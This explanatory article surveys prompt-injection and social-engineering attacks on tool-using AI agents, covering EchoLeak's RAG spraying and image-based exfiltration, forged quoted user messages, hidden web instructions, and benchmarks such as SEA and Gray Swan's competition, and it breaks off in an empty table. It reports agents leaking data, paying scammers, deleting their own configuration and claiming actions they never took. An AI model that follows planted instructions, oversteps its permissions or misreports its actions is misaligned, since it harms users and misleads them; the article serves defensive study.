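# Social-engineering and prompt-injection attacks on tool-using AI agents, and defences such as signing and sandboxing

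## What a tool-using agent is and what an attacker can reach

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so the text it produces can send an email, run a command or make a payment. The model works from text alone, and much of that text comes from people other than the user. Anyone who can get text to the model can try to turn the agent's permissions against the user, without finding a software bug. Security researchers have studied these attacks since 2022 as prompt injection, and more recently as a form of social engineering, which means deceiving people into misusing their own access. Some defences scan content or check who released a component before it reaches the model. Others limit what the surrounding software will carry out, through narrow credentials, user confirmation or a sandbox.

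### One pass through the loop

Suppose an assistant has two tools, one that reads a mailbox and one that sends mail. The user asks it to summarise the morning's messages and reply to anyone asking about Thursday's meeting. Any agent handles such a request in much the same way, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The agent's software first assembles a prompt from the maker's standing instructions, a list of the available tools with descriptions, and the user's request. This prompt is the model's context, which is all the text it has as input at that moment. The software converts the text into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The software converts the reply back into text, which is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that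 names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the call would name the mail-reading tool and give today's date.

So far the model has only written a short request in a fixed format. An ordinary program parses that request, logs in to the mailbox with the user's credentials, fetches the messages and appends them to the prompt. Then it queries the model again with the longer text. The model may now propose a call to the sending tool, with a recipient and a body. If it does, the program sends the message and appends a confirmation. The cycle repeats until the model answers the user without calling a tool. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that happens.

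Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, until the conversation grows so long that the software replaces it with a shorter version. A sentence from the third email is therefore still in the context when the model proposes its tenth action. The program that executes the model's calls does not evaluate why the model made them, so it will send any well-formed email unless someone has written a check that stops it.

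### Instructions and data in one stream

After the first tool call, the assistant's context holds text from its maker, the user and everyone who wrote to the user that morning. The software labels each piece with a role. Bolin gives the order of priority for OpenAI's models as system, developer, user, assistant. Text returned by a tool should carry no authority. The model should use it but never obey it, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put it in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. But the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence, so whether they affect the model's behaviour depends on what it learned in training.

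Databases once had a problem that looks very similar. A website that lets visitors search for a username might build its query by inserting the visitor's input directly into a command written in SQL, the standard database language. A visitor can then type punctuation that ends the name early, followed by a command of their own, and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameter binding prevents it. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as a value. If the visitor types a command to delete a table, the database searches for a user with that name instead of running the command.

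Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared prompt injection to SQL injection and hoped for the same fix, a model that would accept instructions through one channel and data through another. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A database engine processes commands and values differently, so a mitigation can enforce a separation that already exists. A language model uses all its input in the same way, to predict the next token. Training a model to prefer real instructions, or marking which passages are data, adds a distinction that the underlying mechanism does not make.

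That argument rests on how the models are built, but Ye and colleagues also looked for a boundary between roles in the models' internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the label. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. The classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct labels and 83% with all labels removed. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text, it still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text. In this model, the style of a passage outweighed its label, and the researchers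 report the same pattern in others.

The effect also appears in agents' behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where it measured the most. Labels and training still have some effect. In another of their tests, a plain fake user command hidden in a web page worked in 0 to 2% of attempts on most models, but in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues attribute the low rates largely to models memorising familiar attacks, and cite human testers who reach success rates near 100% on models with almost perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence about how a model will handle new ones. This limitation does not apply to parameter binding, which does not depend on having seen an attack before.

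### What the attacks are called

Five terms recur in this field, and writers do not always keep them apart.

| Term | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Types instructions into the conversation | A visitor tells a shop's support agent to drop its rules on refunds |
| Indirect prompt injection | Places instructions in outside content that the agent will process | An email to the user contains an order addressed to the assistant |
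| Jailbreaking | Gets a model to produce what its safety training should prevent | A user wraps a forbidden request in a fictional scene |
| Social engineering of an agent | Makes false claims of identity, authority, urgency or agreement | A sender poses as the user's accountant and asks for a tax file |
| Technical exploit | Uses a flaw in program code | A malformed attachment makes the mail program run the attacker's code |

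The direct form of prompt injection came first. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence, would instead follow an instruction contained in it. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, though the phrase had already appeared on Twitter that May, the same month that the security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI. Within a week of Goodside's demonstration, strangers were getting a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot to post nonsense and mock threats, which embarrassed the company but did little other harm.

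Once models began to fetch text for themselves, attackers could plant instructions in that text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) described this as indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never touches the victim's system. The researchers sorted delivery methods by how much the attacker has to do. An attacker can leave text on a public page for a search to retrieve, email it to the victim, or trick users into pasting it in themselves. They found that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when the person viewing the page could not see it. They also sketched a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions, looks up private data and mails it out, with no human involved.

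Jailbreaking is the term most often confused with prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By Willison's definitions, a jailbreak attacks the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection attacks an application and is possible only if that application combines trusted and untrusted text. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used catalogues of AI threats, from OWASP and MITRE, instead classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The distinction is worth keeping for agents because a safety filter checks for harmful requests, and an injected request can be harmless in itself. "Forward the March invoice to this address" is an ordinary request for an email assistant, but it is an attack when it comes from an attacker rather than the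 user.

The terms also overlap because they sort attacks by different properties. "Indirect" describes how the text reached the agent, "jailbreak" what it is meant to overcome, and "social engineering" how it persuades. One email can fit all three terms. An attack can also succeed with a false statement and no instruction. If a supplier's message gives a new bank account number, an agent that pays invoices may use it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a shift toward deception. Early injections could be blunt orders planted in a Wikipedia article, but as models got better at ignoring those, attackers began to supply a pretext. Detecting the attack then becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

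### The confused deputy

Malicious text is dangerous mainly because the agent has permissions that the text's author lacks. Computer security had a name for this problem, the "confused deputy", decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977, set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates users' code, in a system directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could record statistics there on how people used the programming language. Users could name a file of their own to receive debugging output. The company's billing file was also in SYSX, and one user who had learned its name entered that name as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed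 that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy argues that the code that wrote debugging output had been correct, and became wrong when somebody else granted the compiler its licence. A list of forbidden file names would not have helped much, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write to the directory. The compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Ambient authority is permission that applies to everything a program does because of who runs it, whatever the task. The compiler had such permission from each user who ran it. Its licence belonged to the compiler itself, whoever ran it, but also applied regardless of the task, covering every write to SYSX.

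The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the user's login, which lets it read every message in the mailbox and send mail to anyone. If a stranger's email leads the model to propose forwarding a contract, the mail server checks the login and finds it valid. The login does not show whether the request originated with the user or the stranger.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them to give. David C accepts that designers can fix a classical confused deputy in this way but calls language models "inherently confusable". Language models do differ from Hardy's compiler, which would reliably use the statistics capability for statistics and the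 user's capability for debugging output because a programmer had written it to do so. An agent that properly holds a capability to send mail can still be persuaded to use it for the wrong person. Capabilities therefore limit what a confused agent can do but don't prevent the confusion. David C relays a stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model is processing somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid the assistant to send mail on the user's authority while processing a stranger's message, which is much of what the user wanted it to do.

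### Three ways in

An attacker's words can reach an agent through conversation, content it reads, and installed components. OpenAI, borrowing terms from software analysis, says an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the email assistant, every incoming message is a source and the sending tool is a sink. To estimate the potential damage, David C suggests assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

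An attacker can use conversation only if the agent will talk to them. A private assistant may talk only to its user, while a support agent talks to the public. More attackers can reach an agent through the content it reads, because they need no account and no contact with the agent, only a page, document or message that it will later process.

Components bring in text and often code. Two kinds dominate, and one is the MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the agent's software requests a list of tools and receives a name, a description and an input format for each. When the model proposes a call, the software passes it to the server and returns the result to the model. The server's author therefore writes text that enters the context through both the tool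 descriptions and the results, and may change the list of tools later. The specification requires the agent's software to treat a server's annotations, which are optional notes on how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. It only recommends that a human be able to deny a call.

A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and, usually, scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the format in October 2025, and the company made it an open standard that December. When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the part of the context that holds the maker's standing instructions. It reads the rest of the file when a task seems to call for it, and can run the scripts without reading them into the context. Anthropic advises installing skills only from trusted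 sources and thoroughly auditing any others.

Many skills come from community registries. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted more than 98,000 skills in two such registries within three months of launch, typically with no security review. Skills run on the user's machine with the user's privileges, so an attacker who gets one installed doesn't need a technical exploit. A script that collects and uploads saved passwords breaks no rule that the operating system enforces, because the system treats it as a program the user ran.

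## Why agents follow plausible instructions

An attacker can misdirect an agent with a message that an office worker would find unremarkable. Developers train models to be helpful, so an agent tends to carry out a request that resembles its assigned task, and nothing in the context proves who has the authority to make that request. In March 2026, OpenAI published an email used in such an attack. External security researchers had reported the attack in 2025, and it worked 50% of the time in testing against ChatGPT.

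### An ordinary work email

In the test, the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that could supply information about a new-employee process. The attacker's email reads like part of that process. It begins like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting last week and mentions documents that the recipient supposedly asked about. The email gives the model no way to check whether the meeting took place.

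A list of three tasks follows. Two are routine: finalising some job descriptions and checking a budget with the finance team. The third concerns an employee's name and address, which the assistant can find elsewhere in the mailbox. The sender then tells the assistant that it has full authorization to process employee profiles and directs it to submit the details to what the sender calls a compliance system.

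The familiar tone suggests that the user knows the sender, and the list makes the harmful step look like routine office work. The email also claims that the step is authorized, which addresses doubts about permission in advance. The destination's official-sounding name makes a leak look like a safeguard. The user's request helped too, because an instruction to check every source encourages the model to follow leads it finds in the mail. But the 50% figure covers one email and one user request, and it cannot show which element persuaded the model. OpenAI also reports that most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

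In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested how a false claim of authorization affects whether an agent follows an instruction. They generated 4,200 pairs of professional emails to an assistant that could send mail, with the emails in each pair differing in a single clause. One email falsely claimed existing authority for a reply, such as a company policy, while the other made an ordinary request or remarked that an automatic reply would be fine. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, replied to 49.8% of the emails even without the false claim, and to 54.0% with it. A version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection replied more often, to 85.1% without the claim and 88.2% with it.

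Agents also overstep when nobody is attacking them. In another test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a colleague's email with two requests. One was for internal work that the user had delegated, such as creating a ticket, and the other was to send an outside contact a message that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed sign-off, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet stopped sending them and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%.

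Users often delegate in casual language without stating the limits of the task, so the agent has to infer them. Examples of legitimate requests help it do this. Sonnet carried out 29.9% of out-of-scope requests when it had only the user's general delegation, but 7.0% after it had handled some legitimate ones. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro improved less and still carried out about a quarter.

### Claims that the agent cannot check

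Sonnet 4.6 did far better than Llama on the plain emails with the false claim, sending an unauthorized reply less than 1% of the time. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second instance of Sonnet write the emails. This attacker could read the agent's standing instructions and had three runs of up to 15 attempts at each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, and its first email worked in 61.4%. Without changes, its emails also succeeded against other models, in 92.6% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% for GPT-5.2 and 63.3% for GPT-5.4.

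The attacker's most common tactic was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. In its written reasoning, the agent identified a plain email claiming authorization as a prompt injection, but described the same permission as something the user had "explicitly stated" when it appeared in a forged quotation. A role label is of limited help here because it can correctly mark the email as outside content, but the model still has to judge whether the quoted message is real.

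Persuasion without forgery was less reliable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacker to use only arguments, such as the harm that a delay would cause the user. These attacks rarely worked on Sonnet. They reached a 79.0% success rate on GPT-5.2, but that figure overstates the effect of argument alone because the attacker often broke its rules by claiming that the user had agreed.

The two researchers explain the results using contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, recipient, subject and type, and on the conditions for sharing it. An attacker can make a false claim about any of these that, if true, would make the action appropriate. Two prompt-injection filters performed close to chance at distinguishing emails with the false claim of authority from those without it.

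Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some honest requests. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Whether the approval is real or an attacker made it up, the agent has the same text in its context and the same results from any checks it was able to make. It therefore pays with the same probability *p* in both cases. The attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1. A more intelligent model faces the same trade-off, because nothing in the context distinguishes the two cases.

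The proof covers only situations that the agent cannot tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not show how often these arise. A cryptographic signature or a call to the department head would distinguish a real approval from an invented one. Refusing some actions outright also does little harm, because nobody has an honest reason to ask for them. How much the argument matters in practice therefore depends on how often agents have a reliable way to check a claim, and whether they use it.

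### Identity, evidence and permission

A check helps only if it addresses the claim that matters. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) distinguishes identity (who sent a message), evidence (what supports its claims) and permission (whether the user has allowed the requested action). A genuine supplier can pass on a wrong account number, and a correct invoice does not mean that the user has approved paying it. Even if ChatGPT had confirmed that the email in OpenAI's example came from a real colleague, it would not have known whether the user wanted an employee's address sent anywhere.

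Meincke and colleagues (2026) found that persuasive framing, including appeals to authority and to earlier commitments, can make language models more likely to comply with objectionable requests. Citing this work, Boots tested whether the same two appeals would lead agents doing legitimate work to exceed what the user had allowed.

The experiments consisted of 1,260 episodes in which Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, played every role. One agent prepared a brief about an event or a resource, while other agents researched and checked it. An adversarial agent tried to get the brief released without the user's approval. A separate program blocked every unapproved release, so Boots counted how often the first agent requested one.

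An appeal to an earlier commitment made an agent much more likely to exceed its permission. Boots compared 60 matched pairs of episodes in which the agent had agreed to prepare a brief and obtain a review of its evidence. An adversarial agent then proposed releasing the brief outside the organisation, and in one episode of each pair it also invoked the earlier agreement. The agent made an unauthorized request in 58 of 60 episodes (96.7%) with that appeal, compared with 26 of 60 (43.3%) without it. In 32 pairs the agent made an unauthorized request only when the appeal was present, and in no pair did it do so only when the appeal was absent. The final brief was correct and properly supported in every episode, including those in which the agent exceeded its permission.

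It is less certain how much of the increase came from the appeal. In the example pair that Boots prints, the appeal replaces a sentence asking the agent to review the proposal on its merits, and losing that prompt to be careful may explain part of the increase. In another 60 episodes, with no earlier agreement, the agent made an unauthorized request every time. The agreement may have made the agent more cautious, and the appeal may have undone that caution. Boots warns that those episodes differed in other ways too, so they cannot settle the question.

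The authority experiment was less informative. The adversarial agent sometimes claimed a role, such as verification coordinator. The first agent never marked an unsupported fact as verified, with or without the claimed role. When the user had not approved an action, the first agent requested it in all 60 episodes under both conditions, so the claimed role could not increase the rate.

A follow-up study, *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), tested how apparent agreement between sources affects agents. Agents marked unsupported claims as verified in 78.3% of cases when several publishers repeated one source, and in 75.0% when a single publisher supplied the same number of reports. The difference was too small to show an effect, though the high starting rate again makes a null result hard to interpret.

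Boots also tested 80 attacks in which every sender's identity was genuine. Showing the agent how each report derived from earlier ones raised unauthorized requests from 47.5% to 76.25%. Boots did not establish why. When the agent also received checks on the evidence and instructions to compare each action with the user's actual permission, the rate fell to 15.0%, and the agent still completed all 80 legitimate tasks. These results come from one very small model in two fictional tasks. They show that an agent can exceed its permissions even when it is shown where a report came from, but they do not provide a rate for the larger models that people use as assistants.

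### Scams in conversation

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests larger models against an attacker that keeps sending messages. The benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, designed with advice from anti-fraud specialists. Each agent works for a fictional user and can operate simulated apps for payments, shopping, messaging and other everyday activities. The attacker poses as someone such as a relative and can only send messages from outside the user's device, so it cannot change the agent's instructions or tool results. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorized transfer or leaks sensitive credentials.

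The tasks have four levels of difficulty. At the first level the attacker knows almost nothing about the user, and at the second it knows basic facts about the family. At both levels the agent can contact relatives, who will deny the attacker's false story. At the third level the attacker has detailed records, such as medical history and past transfers, and the agent cannot reach anyone to check. At the fourth level, accomplices answer the agent's calls and messages and confirm the story.

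On the Chinese tasks, attack success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B. On the English tasks, where GPT-6 was not tested, they ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. Every agent had standard instructions to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel, but no model verified more than 31.6% of the checkable claims in the Chinese tasks, and the average was about 14.5%.

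Success rose sharply at the third level, and He and colleagues conclude that the ability to verify is the primary defence. But the design does not isolate that factor, because between the second and third levels the attacker also learns far more about the user and follows a longer plan, with five to eight steps instead of one to three. Verification can also fail when an agent uses it. In one fourth-level conversation, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available sources, but accomplices backed the story and the agent sent $6,550 in six payments.

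Another conversation shows how an agent can catch one kind of fraud and miss another. An attacker posing as the user's mother described a medical emergency and obtained 10,250 yuan from the model GLM-5 in six payments, starting with 50 yuan. When the attacker sent a link to a page for connecting a payment account, GLM-5 declined to use it and advised going to the hospital's own counter, but it showed no similar caution about the person asking. He et al. repeatedly found this pattern of small first payments, which they attribute to agents judging each request separately without considering the total.

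They also counted *ungrounded action claims*, in which an agent says it has done something, such as calling the police, without making the corresponding tool call. Plans and promises do not count. Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims across the 160 Chinese tasks and GPT-6 made 54. He and colleagues infer that much of Opus's apparent safety comes from these claims. The totals cannot establish this, because they do not show whether the false claims occurred in the conversations where the attack failed. Either way, the claims are a problem for the user, who may believe that the agent has made a payment or warned a relative.

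He and colleagues then repeated the tasks with overt prompt injection added to the attacker's messages, such as an order to ignore safety rules. They also tested two models with a safety prompt that added five rules, including one to verify identity before any transfer. The table gives their attack success rates.

| Model | Chinese | Chinese with injection | English | English with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
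| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 70.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Injection made GPT-5.4 far more vulnerable in both languages but made Opus 4.6 less vulnerable. He et al. suggest that Opus recognises the injected instruction and becomes more suspicious of the whole conversation. Adding a crude injection can therefore make a convincing lie less effective, at least against some models. They conclude that resisting social engineering and resisting injection are separate abilities, so a good score on one kind of test would be weak evidence of how a model will do on the other.

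With the safety prompt, GPT-5.4 had its best result, one successful attack in 160 Chinese tasks, but that protection largely disappeared under injection. In separate Chinese tasks where a real contact made a legitimate request, GPT-5.4 already refused 45.0% of the time without the prompt, and it refused 55.0% of the time with it. With the same prompt, GLM-5 completed 90.0% of the legitimate requests and verified most of them first, but attackers still succeeded in 36.9% of the Chinese scams. Its ungrounded action claims also rose from 187 to 221.

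GPT-5.4 played the attacker throughout, including against itself, and another attacker might produce a different ranking. The simulated apps also lack protections that real payment services have, such as multi-factor authentication and delayed transactions. Success also depended heavily on who wrote the attack plans. Against Qwen3-8B, the human-written plans succeeded 84.3% of the time and the best model-written set 31.3%, partly because the models asked for unrealistic sums too early. Each human-written plan took about an hour to write, so the success rates for those plans describe fairly careful scams.

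### Agents with working accounts

Tests in simulated apps don't show whether agents behave the same way with real email and chat accounts. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents such accounts, along with persistent memory and the ability to run commands, and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The study collects cases and does not estimate how often attacks succeed.

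Many requests needed hardly any deception. Agents using either model carried out commands for people who had no connection to the agents' owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. In one case, a researcher told a Kimi agent that some emails had gone missing, rejected its suggestions, accused it of breaching privacy and said time was running out. The researcher then asked for a list of all recent emails to speed up the search. The agent returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later supplied the text of nine emails. Another Kimi agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but disclosed the number when a researcher asked for the email itself.

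Faking an identity was easier in some settings than in others. One researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of the agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already dealt with this researcher, it noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused to comply. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, the agent accepted them as its owner, then deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access.

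The two Claude agents did resist one impersonation attempt. A researcher posing as their owner emailed them, claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate and checked with the owner on Discord. They were right to refuse, but Shapira and colleagues point out that the check was circular, since an impostor in control of the Discord account would have given the same reassurance.

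Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the lack of a *stakeholder model*, a reliable representation of whom the agent serves, who else it deals with and what it owes to each. OpenClaw's standing instructions name an owner, but the model cannot verify who that is. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully.

The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys* describes a test with a similar result. The security company Varonis connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox filled with fake company data and ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The agent gave cloud credentials and a customer list to an impersonator after a single email. A report on ThreatCluster adds that instructions written specifically to detect phishing still failed when the request seemed urgent. Like GLM-5 in the simulated medical emergency,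 the agent was better at judging links than at judging people, and it blocked a fraudulent gift-card page and a malicious app posing as a timesheet service.

The clearest evidence of resistance comes from a public challenge in 2026, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an OpenClaw agent running on Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. Irarrázaval counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days (*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, 2026). In June, Willison (2026) reported that the total had reached about 6,000 attempts and that nobody had obtained the secret.

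The agent in this challenge had an easier decision to make than the office assistant Varonis set up. Its instructions named the file and forbade disclosing it under any circumstances, and no honest sender had a reason to ask for it, so the agent could refuse every request for the file without rejecting a legitimate one. For the office assistant, answering a colleague's request for company data could be part of its job. Irarrázaval's agent also did not write back, so senders could not build trust over several messages or adjust their story to its answers, as the attacker in SEA could.

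### Whether more capable models resist better

In SEA, the weakest model, Qwen3-8B, was also the easiest to deceive on the Chinese tasks. The pattern is less clear among the strongest models. Attacks on the Chinese tasks succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 18.1% against GPT-5.4, a difference of two tasks out of 160. When He and colleagues repeated small groups of tasks three times, success rates typically varied by more than that between runs. But GPT-6 had a substantial advantage when the attacker added injection.

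Tests of indirect prompt injection also show no simple trend with model capability. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, reports success rates of 26.3% against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. A low rate for a small model may be partly misleading, because some attacks require an agent competent enough to carry them out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, gives a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success. A negative correlation would mean that attacks succeed less often against more capable models, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, larger models resisted better, with attack success of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. The researchers conclude that a model's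 family and training matter more than its general capability.

SEA tested GPT-6 only in Chinese, and Boots tested only Qwen3-4B, so neither study can show how widely any recent improvement applies. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does, but adds that using one is not always feasible or affordable. It compares today's agents to customer-support workers who can issue refunds. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and some workers will believe them, so companies use software to limit how much any one worker can give away.

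## Instructions hidden in pages, emails and documents

An attacker who plants instructions in outside content can write them once and wait for an agent to retrieve them during an innocent task, whereas a scammer who messages an agent has to keep the conversation going. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports pre-release tests of the model, gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. The email can compromise every agent that summarises it, and the attacker doesn't have to choose individual victims.

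### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an attacker could steal company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's email and documents. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft completed its fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11.

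Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an employee asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in the data that the employee can access and adds them to the model's context. The attacker therefore has to write something that the search will pick up. In Aim Labs' method, which it called "RAG spraying", the attacker sends a long email that breaks into many passages, or several emails worded to match questions that employees are likely to ask.

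Suppose an employee then asks Copilot about the company's leave policy. The search returns the attacker's passage along with the genuine documents. The passage contains instructions for the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Willison (2025) had already seen this last step in a dozen other products. Usually, the assistant's reply contains a link with the stolen data in its address, and clicking it sends the data to the attacker's server log. EchoLeak needed no click, because a program that automatically loads images requests each one from its address as soon as it displays a reply, and that request can send out data just as a click does.

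Copilot never exceeded the employee's permissions. It could read the documents because the employee could, much as Hardy's compiler could write to the billing file. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attack could take anything in Copilot's context and did not require the user to do anything in particular.

Microsoft had a classifier meant to detect injected instructions and a step that redacted links. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack evaded both. It thus combined text that misled the model with gaps in the software around it. Microsoft's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, calls the flaw "AI command injection", as if it were related to SQL injection. A developer can patch a gap in link redaction, but that closes only one route for leaking data, and the model may still follow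 the next instructions it reads in an email.

EchoLeak had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

This attack depended on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data. An assistant that summarises mail must handle private data and read what strangers write, so its designer has the most freedom to restrict how it sends data out.

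### Instructions planted on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two criminal campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, that placed instructions for AI agents on public websites. In both campaigns, the attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find their pages. They hid the instructions from human visitors by positioning text off the screen or placing it in structured metadata, which software reads to learn what a page is about.

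One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and led them through a payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The key was worthless. Zscaler said the site also tried to cheat human developers. People and agents could both plausibly need to pay for a licence during a programming job.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, at a slightly misspelled address. The site contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first.

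Zscaler ran its own agent against both sites with 26 models. Four made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. In the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, the same planted text fooled none of the models.

These payments took place in a laboratory. Mascellino reports no victim and no stolen money, so the campaigns are evidence of attempts but not of success. The absence of known victims is only weak reassurance, because a developer whose agent spent $3 on a licence key may never find out that the key was fake, and a good attack gives the agent a reason not to mention the purchase.

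### One model, many success rates

In the public competition that found no clear link between capability and resistance, 464 people made more than 272,000 attack attempts over three weeks against 13 models from several developers. The 41 scenarios included email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, counted an attempt as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

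Opus 4.5 did much worse on another Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times the rate in the competition. Much of the gap is probably because the competition total includes failed attempts by people who were still experimenting.

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks submitted to its competitions, choosing 1,804 that worked well across different models and setting them in 37 scenarios. Its partners in the project included the British and American government institutes for AI security and model developers, so the benchmark is not entirely independent of the companies whose models it tests. Anthropic reports Fable 5.1's results on the benchmark and on tests in which an automated attacker called Shade refines its attacks over many attempts. The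 table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, where Anthropic reports it, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | No injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
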